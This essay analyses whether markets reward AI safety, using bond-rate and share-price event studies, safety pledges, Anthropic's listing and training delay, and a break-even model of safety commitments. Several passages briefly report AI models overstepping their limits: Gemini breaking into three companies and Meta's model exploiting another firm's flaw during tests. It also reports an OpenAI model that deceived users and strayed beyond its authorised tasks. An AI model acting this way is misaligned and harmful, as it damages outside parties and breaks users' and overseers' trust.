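If investors expected AI to transform the economy or destroy it, the effect should reach assets that have nothing to do with AI companies. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the standard theory,

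real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + δ − allowance for uncertainty

where growth is the expected yearly growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money is useless. With γ at 2, an extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by 2 points, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk raises it by 1 point. Uncertainty works the other way, because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution.

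Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how interest rates on US government bonds moved around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term rates fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access. In theory, rates would have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

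To check that the falls were not chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with the results for 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the falls over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release remained significant, but those over 30 days either side did not. They also split the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, changed afterwards. Rates fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner, and changed little around the other 13.

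Taken literally, the simple model implies that the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.93% or more before the first release. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

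Changes in extinction risk cannot be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one due on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so if only that risk changed, their prices should move in proportion. But around the releases, the ratio between the two prices shifted for bonds with long maturities.

Several economists have proposed other reasons for the fall. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI may enrich people who own risky assets while leaving buyers of government bonds worse off, so that bond buyers save more even as the economy grows. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them. Howard Kung and co-authors suggest that faster growth would make the US government's debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring that debt against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern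 in it.

The results suggest that investors take the economic effects of AI seriously, since these releases moved a very large market with no direct link to AI companies. But the results provide no evidence that investors become more afraid of extinction with each new model. The S&P 500 index of large US companies and Nvidia's shares also showed little consistent movement around the releases.

### Why shareholders aren't paid for extinction risk

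Investors normally earn extra return for bearing a risk because they will be alive to enjoy the gain or suffer the loss. Extinction would leave nobody to suffer a loss or collect on a bet. An investor who thinks the market underestimates the risk could sell shares short, but she would profit only if other investors came to agree with her before the disaster. She could also borrow money to spend now, and such borrowing should push up interest rates, but few people can borrow much against a distant future.

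A risk of extinction still lowers share prices, but it does so for every company. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would cut the $100 share to $96.77 for an AI developer or a soap company, if both have the same required return and growth. If one AI developer then made a commitment that credibly halved the risk, its share and the soap company's would both rise by 1.6%, and an event study would find an abnormal return of about zero.

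A developer that makes up 2% of the market therefore captures about 2% of its safety commitment's value to shareholders as a whole, and none of the value people place on their own survival. An index fund also owns the other 98%, so its investors have a financial reason to press for the commitment. But they have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's shares than for a rival's, because they benefit from the commitment whichever shares they hold.

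Share prices can reflect the risk of smaller disasters, because shareholders would survive them and lose money. For example, a cyberattack could lead to lawsuits or a ban on a developer's best model. A commitment that reduced this kind of risk would benefit the company's own shareholders most.

### Exposure to AI, and caution about it

Although the market as a whole barely reacts to new models, some shares gain relative to others. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied these differences using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026. They built an index of AI use from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users, then measured how closely each company's share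 price moved with it.

Shares in the fifth of companies most exposed to AI use returned 60.4 basis points a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth, equivalent to about 31 percentage points a year. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, the gap was 1.7 percentage points, or an only marginally significant 0.9 points after adjusting for known risk factors. In weeks without major releases, the gap was still 34.3 basis points a week.

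These are realised returns from a little over two years in which AI spread quickly. Borri and colleagues accept that investors may have been revising their forecasts of which companies AI would help, in which case the gap would be a poor guide to future returns. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its users are probably more technical than most.

Exposure to model releases was highest in retail and lowest in health and everyday consumer goods, so many of the companies that gain from a release use AI without developing it. If a safety commitment leads a developer to delay a model, part of the cost may fall on these companies' shareholders, who have no vote at the developer.

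Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, come closer to measuring caution. They searched 2.87 million patents held by Chinese listed companies for AI designed to work with people, explain its decisions and respect ethical limits. In 16,461 observations from 2015 to 2023, companies with more such patents had less firm-specific risk, meaning their share prices moved less for reasons unrelated to the market. The effect was stronger where executives owned more of the company and weaker where the chief executive had a background in information technology.

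In Merton's model, lower firm-specific risk reduces the return investors require, but mainly for companies with few owners. Lower risk might help a small Chinese manufacturer but would do almost nothing for Alphabet, which nearly every fund holds. A patent also protects an invention the company can profit from, whereas a safety commitment restricts what the company may do. And a company with a stable business may find it easier to afford this research, so the patents need not be the cause of the stability.

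Liu and colleagues also cite the jump in IBM's share price when it announced a partnership with strong governance features, and conclude that investors reward a human-centred approach. But the partnership put Anthropic's models into IBM's products, so investors could have bought the shares because of the sales they expected from it.

### Pledges made and dropped

Dated safety news about particular companies allows a more direct test. The table's last column shows each share's movement minus the S&P 500's, which assumes that shares move one for one with the market.

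| Date | Safety news | Company | Share price | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | First White House pledges | Alphabet | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.7 points |
| 21 July 2023 | First White House pledges | Microsoft | −0.9% | 0.0% | −0.9 points |
| 21 July 2023 | First White House pledges | Meta | −2.7% | 0.0% | −2.7 points |
| 12 September 2023 | Second round of pledges | Nvidia | −0.7% | −0.6% | −0.1 points |
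| 5 February 2025 | Day after Google dropped its weapons pledge | Alphabet | −7.3% | +0.4% | −7.7 points |
| 18–23 September 2026 | Report that Gemini had broken into companies | Alphabet | −3.8% | +0.9% | −4.7 points |

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made the same promises to the White House on the same Friday in July 2023, but their share price changes that day differed by up to 3.4 percentage points. Meta had fallen by about 4% the day before. The shares may also have moved because Nasdaq had announced that it would cut the weight of the largest companies in its Nasdaq-100 index from the following Monday, so funds that track the index had to sell some of their holdings. The pledges probably gave investors little new information, because most of these companies already tested their models before release.

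When Nvidia, Palantir and Adobe signed the second round of the White House AI safety pledge in September, shares in all three fell over the week. InvestorPlace's *Nvidia's White House AI Safety Pledge Means Nothing for NVDA Stock Investors* (2023) attributed the falls to the wider market. It also suggested that better relations with the government could help the companies, especially Palantir, which sells to government agencies. If so, a rise in the share price would have reflected expected contracts, and not necessarily any concern for safety.

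The fall in Alphabet's share price after Google weakened its AI principles is the largest move in the table and perhaps the least informative. The 2018 principles had listed weapons and certain kinds of surveillance among the uses Google would not pursue, and Google removed that list on 4 February 2025. The same evening, Alphabet reported lower cloud revenue than analysts had expected and said it would invest about $75 billion that year, far more than they had forecast. Investors therefore had good financial reasons to sell the next day. If the dropped pledge had caused a tenth of the fall, its effect would have been about 0.8%, close to the average loss that Krüger found after bad news about a company's conduct, and nobody could have separated it from the rest of the fall.

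Microsoft's shares reacted more clearly to a crisis at OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor. They fell 1.7% on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and rose 2.1% on the next trading day, after Microsoft said it would hire him. Many outsiders thought a dispute over safety led to the dismissal, although the board said it was because he had not been candid with them. Whatever the board's motive, investors seem to have worried about losing the people who built the models.

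### When models broke into real companies

On 18 September 2026 Reuters reported that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Faces Gemini Security Questions* (2026). The break-ins had happened during a test in May. Investors did not react at first, according to Holloway (2026), *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*. A few days later the German report *Alphabet profitiert trotz KI-Sicherheitsdebatte* (2026) described the shares as rising despite the disclosure. By the close on 23 September they were down 3.8% on the week, at $337.83, according to Terzo (2026), *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own*.

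So journalists reported no reaction, a gain and a loss within days of the same news, depending on when they looked. If Terzo's week began at the close on 18 September, the S&P 500 rose about 0.9% over the same three trading days, and Alphabet's abnormal return was about −4.7%. If Alphabet's shares typically move 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, an abnormal return of this size would arise by chance in roughly one three-day period in 14.

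A stock's measured performance also depends on the benchmark. On 21 September the S&P 500 rose 1.49%, while the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta rose 4.16% (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat*, 2026). Alphabet's performance that day would therefore look 2.7 percentage points worse against its sector than against the S&P 500. Much of that difference came from Meta, which gained 11.4% after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target for the shares.

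Other events also weighed on Alphabet. On 23 September, oil prices and bond yields rose, and Amazon helped drag the market down along with Alphabet, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends down as oil prices, Treasury yields rise* (2026). Amazon had no part in the Gemini disclosure. Alphabet's 4.7% fall was also implausibly large for the harm involved. At a market value of about $4.1 trillion, it amounted to around $200 billion, far more than any likely compensation to three companies. The break-ins could explain the whole fall only if investors expected heavy regulation or a large loss of customers.

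Investors could even have welcomed the news. Google said the model had recognised it was overstepping and stopped by itself. Terzo points out that the incident might invite regulation but also supports Google's claim to sell strong cybersecurity tools. Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in the previous quarter, to $24.77 billion, which gave investors a much bigger reason to hold the shares.

Meta's disclosure in August is an even weaker test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 5 August, while Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) dates it to Thursday. Meta said that a testing contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. OpenAI and Anthropic had already described similar cases, and in the same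 week the UK's AI Security Institute reported that those two companies' models had taken unauthorised action online during its own tests. By then investors had good reason to think that any developer running such tests might have a similar incident, so they learned little about Meta in particular.

The strongest market reaction to safety news in 2026 affected the whole industry. In mid-September, warnings from the leaders of large AI companies set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to The Straits Times. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates that week for the first time in three years, which would have hurt technology shares anyway. By 21 September the Nasdaq had closed at a record high, and investors were pointing to signs that AI spending was still growing. If the warnings caused much of the fall, investors probably feared that a slowdown would reduce that spending.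 That fear lowers the share prices of careful and careless developers alike, and of the companies that sell them chips.

Alphabet's shares had their worst day in more than 20 years on 29 October, while about four in five S&P 500 companies rose (Fortune, *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026). The fall must have been larger than the one of about 11% in March 2020. Company-specific moves of this size are rare, but a single one can outweigh years of a small safety premium.

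### Too few developers to compare

Models of investor taste predict that shares in safer developers earn lower returns over time. A researcher could test this without studying price reactions to news, but there are hardly any listed developers to compare.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades rank Google above Meta and Meta above xAI. Finding the same order, or its reverse, in the returns on Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would mean very little, because three companies fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Adding Anthropic lowers that chance to one in 24, but its shares have traded for only a few weeks.

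More years of data would not solve this, because the companies differ in many other ways. Buying Alphabet and selling Meta short is mainly a bet on search engines and cloud computing against social media. Adding SpaceX brings in rockets and satellites. Founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta but not at Microsoft. With only four companies and dozens of differences, many of the differences will match the safety ranking equally well, and no statistical adjustment can show which of them investors are paying for. Alphabet's shares rose 34.2% in the year to 23 September 2026, but its cloud business also grew, so the rise alone does not show that investors rewarded its safety record.

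Even without these differences, it would take about 24,000 years to detect a premium of 39 basis points, the greenium for one standard deviation of greenness, if the yearly gap between two developers' returns typically varies by 30 percentage points. Studies of sin stocks and polluters reduce the noise by averaging over hundreds or thousands of companies. Shen and Borri and colleagues can do the same because thousands of companies have some exposure to AI. But only a handful of these companies build the most capable models, and so have the kind of safety commitment that an investor could reward.

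Changes in one company's share price are easier to interpret than price differences between companies, because a company's business changes little from day to day. But developers have mostly chosen when to release their safety news, and in February 2025 Google released its news on the day of its earnings report. Audit findings published on fixed dates would avoid this problem.

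## Anthropic and OpenAI: funding rounds, a stock listing and a delayed model

Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI, so a safety decision that affects their business should also affect their value. Both companies made such decisions in 2026. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, refused some military uses of its models and later delayed training a new one. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. But Anthropic was private until 19 November and OpenAI is still private, so for most of the year the only prices came from funding rounds.

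| Date in 2026 | Event | Nearest price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic raises money | Valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February | Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy and drops its general commitment to pause | None |
| 27 February | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon announces that it will label the company a supply-chain risk | None |
| 28 May | Anthropic raises $65 billion | Valuation of $965 billion |
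| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the industry to slow down | None |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | $70–78 a share, the range announced on 10 November |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | $83 offer price, $97.17 at the close |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | $106.45 at the close, up 15.9% |

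### Two funding rounds

Anthropic's February round came 12 days before the company rewrote its policy, so the $380 billion valuation could reflect the rewrite only if investors knew it was coming. The next valuation, on 28 May, was $965 billion, including $65 billion of new money, according to Anthropic (2026). Without the new money, it was $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February valuation.

Anthropic had meanwhile become less cautious in one respect, by giving up its general commitment to pause, but had shown caution by refusing the government's terms for military use. The new valuation reflects both decisions and very fast sales growth. If the two decisions together had changed the company's value by 5%, the effect would have been $45 billion, which would be impossible to identify within a $520 billion increase.

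Private valuations also tend to reflect the views of optimists. An investor who thinks a listed company is reckless can sell its shares short and push the price down, but she can't easily do that to a private company. She stays out of the round, and the investors who take part set the valuation. Those who bought in May could expect to sell before long, because Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the regulator four days later. Some of the higher valuation may have reflected the approaching listing.

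### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's public prospectus lists human extinction, uninsurable disasters and customers lost over the dispute with the government among the risks of its business. These warnings are weak evidence of what the company or its investors believe. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of.

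Anthropic presents safety as a selling point in the same document. On the cover page, before any financial results, it links its unusual governance to its commitment to AI safety.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies closely, argues that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly. It offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow down only if the whole industry did. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build the next ones. Legal risk may explain some of this reticence, because breaking a firm promise to slow down could have led to lawsuits.

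An investor who believed the prospectus in October would not have expected Anthropic to delay a model on its own, so the 30 November announcement was probably a surprise.

The reported loss of about $80 billion is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can afford to be cautious. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable when the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could easily afford a six-week delay. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing capacity, so it will probably need to raise more money, and its share price will affect how much it can raise.

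### The listing

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It sold 980 million at $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November. Investors had been able to read about the risks of extinction and uninsurable disasters for three weeks, yet they wanted more shares at a higher price. They may have liked the company's caution, or wanted to own a fast-growing AI developer whatever its views on safety.

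Press reports of how much the offering raised range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion because they include different share sales. The initial 980 million shares brought in $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to sell another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. A separate private sale of shares added $26 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Nearly $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, so Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

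Anthropic's shares lost half of their opening gain on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). On the second day they traded at around $86 (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026). The following week they fell into the $70s.

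The fall in Anthropic's shares has simpler explanations than criticism of its safety record. Dina describes a worldwide sell-off in which Taiwan's market fell 6.7% in a day, amid worries about Nvidia after its chief executive's sudden departure and about the prospect of stricter rules on data centres after the Democrats' midterm victories. The criticism had been unusually visible, however. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable ones. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

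### The delay and the share price

Amodei announced the delay in an essay on Monday 30 November. He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

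The essay described other sacrifices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

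The shares had closed at about $91.88 on the previous trading day. On Monday they opened at $96.63, up 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Nolan reported a rise of roughly 7% at the open, probably because the price kept climbing in the first minutes. The shares closed at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* (2026).

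The shares gained 15.86% that day, while the S&P 500 rose 0.65% and the Nasdaq 1.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Subtracting either index's gain leaves an abnormal return between 14 and 15.5 percentage points. These estimates are rough because the shares had traded for only six days.

| Date | Anthropic | S&P 500 at the close |
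|---|---|---|
| 25 November | $82.79 | 7,182 |
| 27 November | $91.88 | 7,297 |
| 30 November | $106.45 | 7,345 |
| 3 December | $121.04 | 7,406 |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | 7,297 |

Except for the $106.45, Anthropic's closing prices in the table are calculated from a later price and its reported percentage change. By 3 December the shares had gained about 32% since the last close before the announcement, while the S&P 500 had gained 1.5%. On the morning of 4 December Anthropic's shares reached $124.17, then fell within minutes to 5.45% below the previous close, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

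### Could the delay have caused the rise?

A rise of 15% is far larger than the likely cost of the delay. If every future payment to Anthropic's shareholders arrived six weeks late, the shares would lose about 0.9% of their value at a required return of 8% a year, or 1.3% at 12%. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six weeks to take customers permanently. A small fall could not be detected in a share this volatile. If its price typically moves 10% a day, roughly what it did in several of its first sessions, an abnormal return of 15 points or more in either direction would happen by chance about one day in seven or eight.

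The rebound in AI shares accounts for part of the rise. Anthropic gained 10.98% on Friday 27 November, before the announcement, while the Nasdaq gained 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). If the shares had moved in the same proportion on Monday, the Nasdaq's gain of 1.45% would have lifted them by about 7%, leaving about 9 percentage points to explain. One day is a poor basis for estimating that proportion, but the Friday gain shows that the shares could rise by a tenth without any news about safety. Other AI shares also rose that Monday. Alphabet gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised one of its models, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports that several big AI shares recovered some of their earlier losses.

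Rumours about cryptography may also have raised Anthropic's share price. Over the weekend, people in the industry speculated that the company had found a way to break encryption that protects much of the internet. On Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered this the most important of several causes. Shares of security companies also rose sharply, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.14% and CrowdStrike up 8.31%, as one would expect if investors thought customers would soon need better protection.

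The papers that Anthropic published that evening were much less dramatic than the rumours. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) noted that the shares still held their gains on Tuesday. If the rumours had driven the price, it should have fallen, but this evidence is not decisive because the rumours turned out to be partly true. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Investors who kept their shares on Tuesday may have suspected that there was more to come.

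The timing of the rise within the day offers a little more evidence. Amodei's essay came out before trading began, so investors who read it quickly could have influenced the opening price, which was up 5.2%. The shares gained another 10.2% between the open and the close, as the Reuters report spread. This suggests that the essay explains at most about a third of the day's gain, and perhaps less, because the opening price also reflected investors' reactions to the weekend's rumours. But the essay could explain more if some investors took hours to digest it.

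Investor relief is a less convincing explanation. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which would have reassured anyone who feared a long pause. But Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus not to expect it to slow down alone. Investors who believed this had no reason to be relieved by a six-week delay.

The delay may have signalled that the next model was valuable, since Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect it from theft. Investors may also have liked the rules that Amodei proposed for all developers. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build the next one. If investors thought these proposals likely to become law, the shares could rise because rivals would have to slow down too, and caution would no longer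 put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

The later gains have a separate cause. Nasdaq had announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). Funds that track the index have to buy the shares, and other investors often buy ahead of them. Any reaction to the delay that built up over several days is therefore hard to separate from this buying.

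### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more than Anthropic's decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived users more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Reuters reported the news on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

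At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's sales at the current monthly rate) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Revenue had stopped growing almost exactly when the company shelved the model.

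If shelving the model caused the whole shortfall, the decision cost OpenAI about $12 billion in annualised revenue, but the true figure is probably much lower. According to media reports cited by Xinhua, the cause was a muted response to GPT-6.2, and customers could also have moved to Anthropic or Google for reasons unrelated to the shelved model. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a safety decision and a measurable commercial disappointment came so close together.

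Public investors can react to OpenAI's decisions only through companies that own part of it or sell to it. Microsoft is too large to be a useful gauge. The Japanese investment group SoftBank has a far larger share of its value in OpenAI, but its shares fell 14.5% on 20 November, in the sell-off after Anthropic's listing, with no notable safety news about OpenAI. With moves of that size, a reaction of 1% or 2% to a shelved model would be hard to detect.

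Investors reacted more clearly to the revenue shortfall. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and its technology companies fell more than 3.8%. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and the data-centre company CoreWeave also fell sharply. Most shares outside technology rose, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), so the news seems to have changed investors' view of AI in particular. Nvidia's 7.81% fall had other causes, including a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

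Investors who sold Oracle that day were worried about how much OpenAI would be able to spend. Shelving a model can cause that worry, but investors will react months later and see it as a sales problem, so an event study of 28 September would miss their reaction.

Public alarm about AI safety may have contributed to OpenAI postponing its own listing, which it is now preparing for next year, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Stalled sales and a falling market are equally good reasons to wait. Until it lists, OpenAI can shelve a model without a public share price reacting the next day, but it cannot raise money from the public.

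### Do investors reward safety or see it as cheap?

The case that investors reward safety starts with Anthropic's share price, which rose by far more than the market after the company announced a delay and moved staff away from building models on 30 November. The gain is also not implausibly large. In the growth formula, a 15% price rise corresponds to a fall of about 40 basis points in the required return on the $100 share, nearly the same as the greenium for one standard deviation of greenness. The 5.2% rise at the open would need a fall of only about 15 basis points.

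Anthropic's history also fits this view. Its valuation more than doubled after it refused the government's terms, and investors paid more than the planned price for shares in a company with a public purpose in its charter.

But Anthropic already had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Six more weeks of security work can hardly have raised investors' view of its safety by a full standard deviation, so a reward for safety is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the rise. The valuation also doubled after the company dropped its commitment to pause, which counts against crediting the refusal alone.

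The opposing case is that investors thought the delay cost almost nothing. By the calculation above, it was worth about 1% of the share price. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial", but he ruled out stopping, and Anthropic continued to sell its existing models. Investors had watched the company replace its pause commitment with weaker terms and say in its prospectus that it would slow down only with its rivals, so they could reasonably expect it to abandon any promise that became expensive.

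This explanation also fits the evidence that share prices fell more after credible climate targets, since a rise suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to give up much profit. Its drawback is that it attributes the whole 15% rise to other causes. But there were plenty of those, and the shares had gained 11% on the previous trading day without any safety announcement. It is therefore the more plausible account of most of the movement, although there could still have been a reward of 1% or 2%, too small to detect in the data.

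A longer delay would be more informative because the cost to shareholders would be larger and harder to dismiss. If Anthropic announced in January that it needed several more months and its shares fell relative to Alphabet and the Nasdaq, that would suggest investors had tolerated the first delay because it was short. By then the shares would have about two months of price history, enough for a rough estimate of how they move with the market. For a clean result, Anthropic would still have to announce the extension on a day without new models, quarterly results or cryptography news.

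## What this implies for keeping or dropping a commitment

A developer that has promised to hold back unsafe models will eventually have a model that fails a safety test while customers are waiting for it. If its managers care only about the company's value, they will keep the promise when fewer accidents, the goodwill of customers and staff, and any cheaper capital are together worth more than the cost of the delay.

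### A break-even calculation

A hypothetical developer worth $1,000 billion delays a model by six or seven weeks, which postpones its profits and costs shareholders about $10 billion. The company uses the time to build safeguards that cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1.5%. Such an accident would destroy 40% of the company's value, or $400 billion, so the safeguards save an average of $2 billion a year (0.5% × $400 billion).

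Suppose also that investors who like caution accept a required return one basis point lower. If the company's shares are priced like the $100 share, with a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the lower return adds about 0.33% to its value, or $3.3 billion. The delay has then paid for itself after

(10 − 3.3)/2 ≈ 3.4 years.

Discounting the savings at 8% a year, while the company and its possible losses grow by 5%, lengthens this to just under four years.

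One basis point is a cautious guess. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gave between 0.4 and 1.7 basis points when investors with 2% of the money shun a company, while the greenium is 39 basis points for one standard deviation of greenness. A fall of three basis points in the cost of capital would pay for the whole delay, but it would raise the share price by only 1%, which an event study could hardly detect. Investors' reaction could therefore determine whether the delay pays for itself without researchers being able to measure it.

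Goodwill is even harder to value. If a reputation for care added 0.5% to all future profits, it would be worth $5 billion. Such a reputation may also help with hiring. The State of AI describes a recruit, Coxon, who joined Anthropic this year because of its safety reputation and found the work sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, before discounting and without any goodwill.

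| Assumption | Cost left after cheaper capital | Loss avoided each year | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $6.7 billion | $2 billion | 3.4 |
| Investors reward caution for only ten years | $9.2 billion | $2 billion | 4.6 |
| Half of the avoidable risk comes from rivals' accidents | $6.7 billion | $1 billion | 6.7 |
| Safeguards cut the yearly risk by only 0.1 points | $6.7 billion | $0.4 billion | 17 |
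| A faster rival takes customers for good | $39 billion | $2 billion | 20 |

In the last row, the company's long-run growth drops from 5% to 4.9%, which costs another $32 billion. With discounting, the delay would take about 30 years to pay off. Managers who expect a rival to release a similar model within weeks would therefore drop a promise they would keep if they were well ahead.

Developers replace their models every few months, so three or four years of savings are realistic only if later models can reuse the same filters and security controls. If the company released one model a year and each needed its own $10 billion delay, the safeguards would have to lower the yearly risk by 2.5 percentage points to cover the cost, which is impossible when the risk is 2%.

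Nobody can measure a fall from 2% to 1.5% or distinguish it from a fall to 1.9%. Two honest executives could therefore disagree about whether to keep the same promise, and an executive who wants to release the model can always choose the smaller estimate.

A company may lose less by breaking a promise than it gained by making it, as happened with companies that missed their climate targets. This may not hold for AI developers, because they attract more attention.

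### Harm to outsiders

The calculation covers only the company's owners. Suppose the same accident would also do $4 trillion of damage to other people, none of which the company would pay for. Cutting the yearly chance of the accident by half a percentage point is worth $20 billion a year to them. With that benefit included, the $10 billion delay would pay for itself in under six months, or in about two years with the faster rival.

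Managers who maximise the company's value have no reason to count harm to people outside it. Legal liability could make them count part of that harm, but only up to what the company can pay. A prospectus is also limited, because its purpose is to warn the people buying the shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. This would inform voters and regulators, but it would not change what a delay costs shareholders.

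For this reason, several experts on corporate law look to governments instead. Strine (2025) stresses that outside regulation remains important for balancing the benefits and risks of companies' use of AI. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reported a Harvard expert's view that public rules for AI's catastrophic risks are inevitable.

### Why promises come to depend on rivals

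Suppose two developers like the one above compete for the same customers, and the safeguards last four years. By delaying, each avoids $8 billion in losses and gains $3.3 billion from cheaper capital, at a cost of $10 billion. If only one delays, $32 billion of value moves to the other. The table gives the developer's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
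|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | +1 | −31 |
| Developer does not delay | +32 | 0 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do slightly better if both delay than if neither does, but each earns more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so neither delays.

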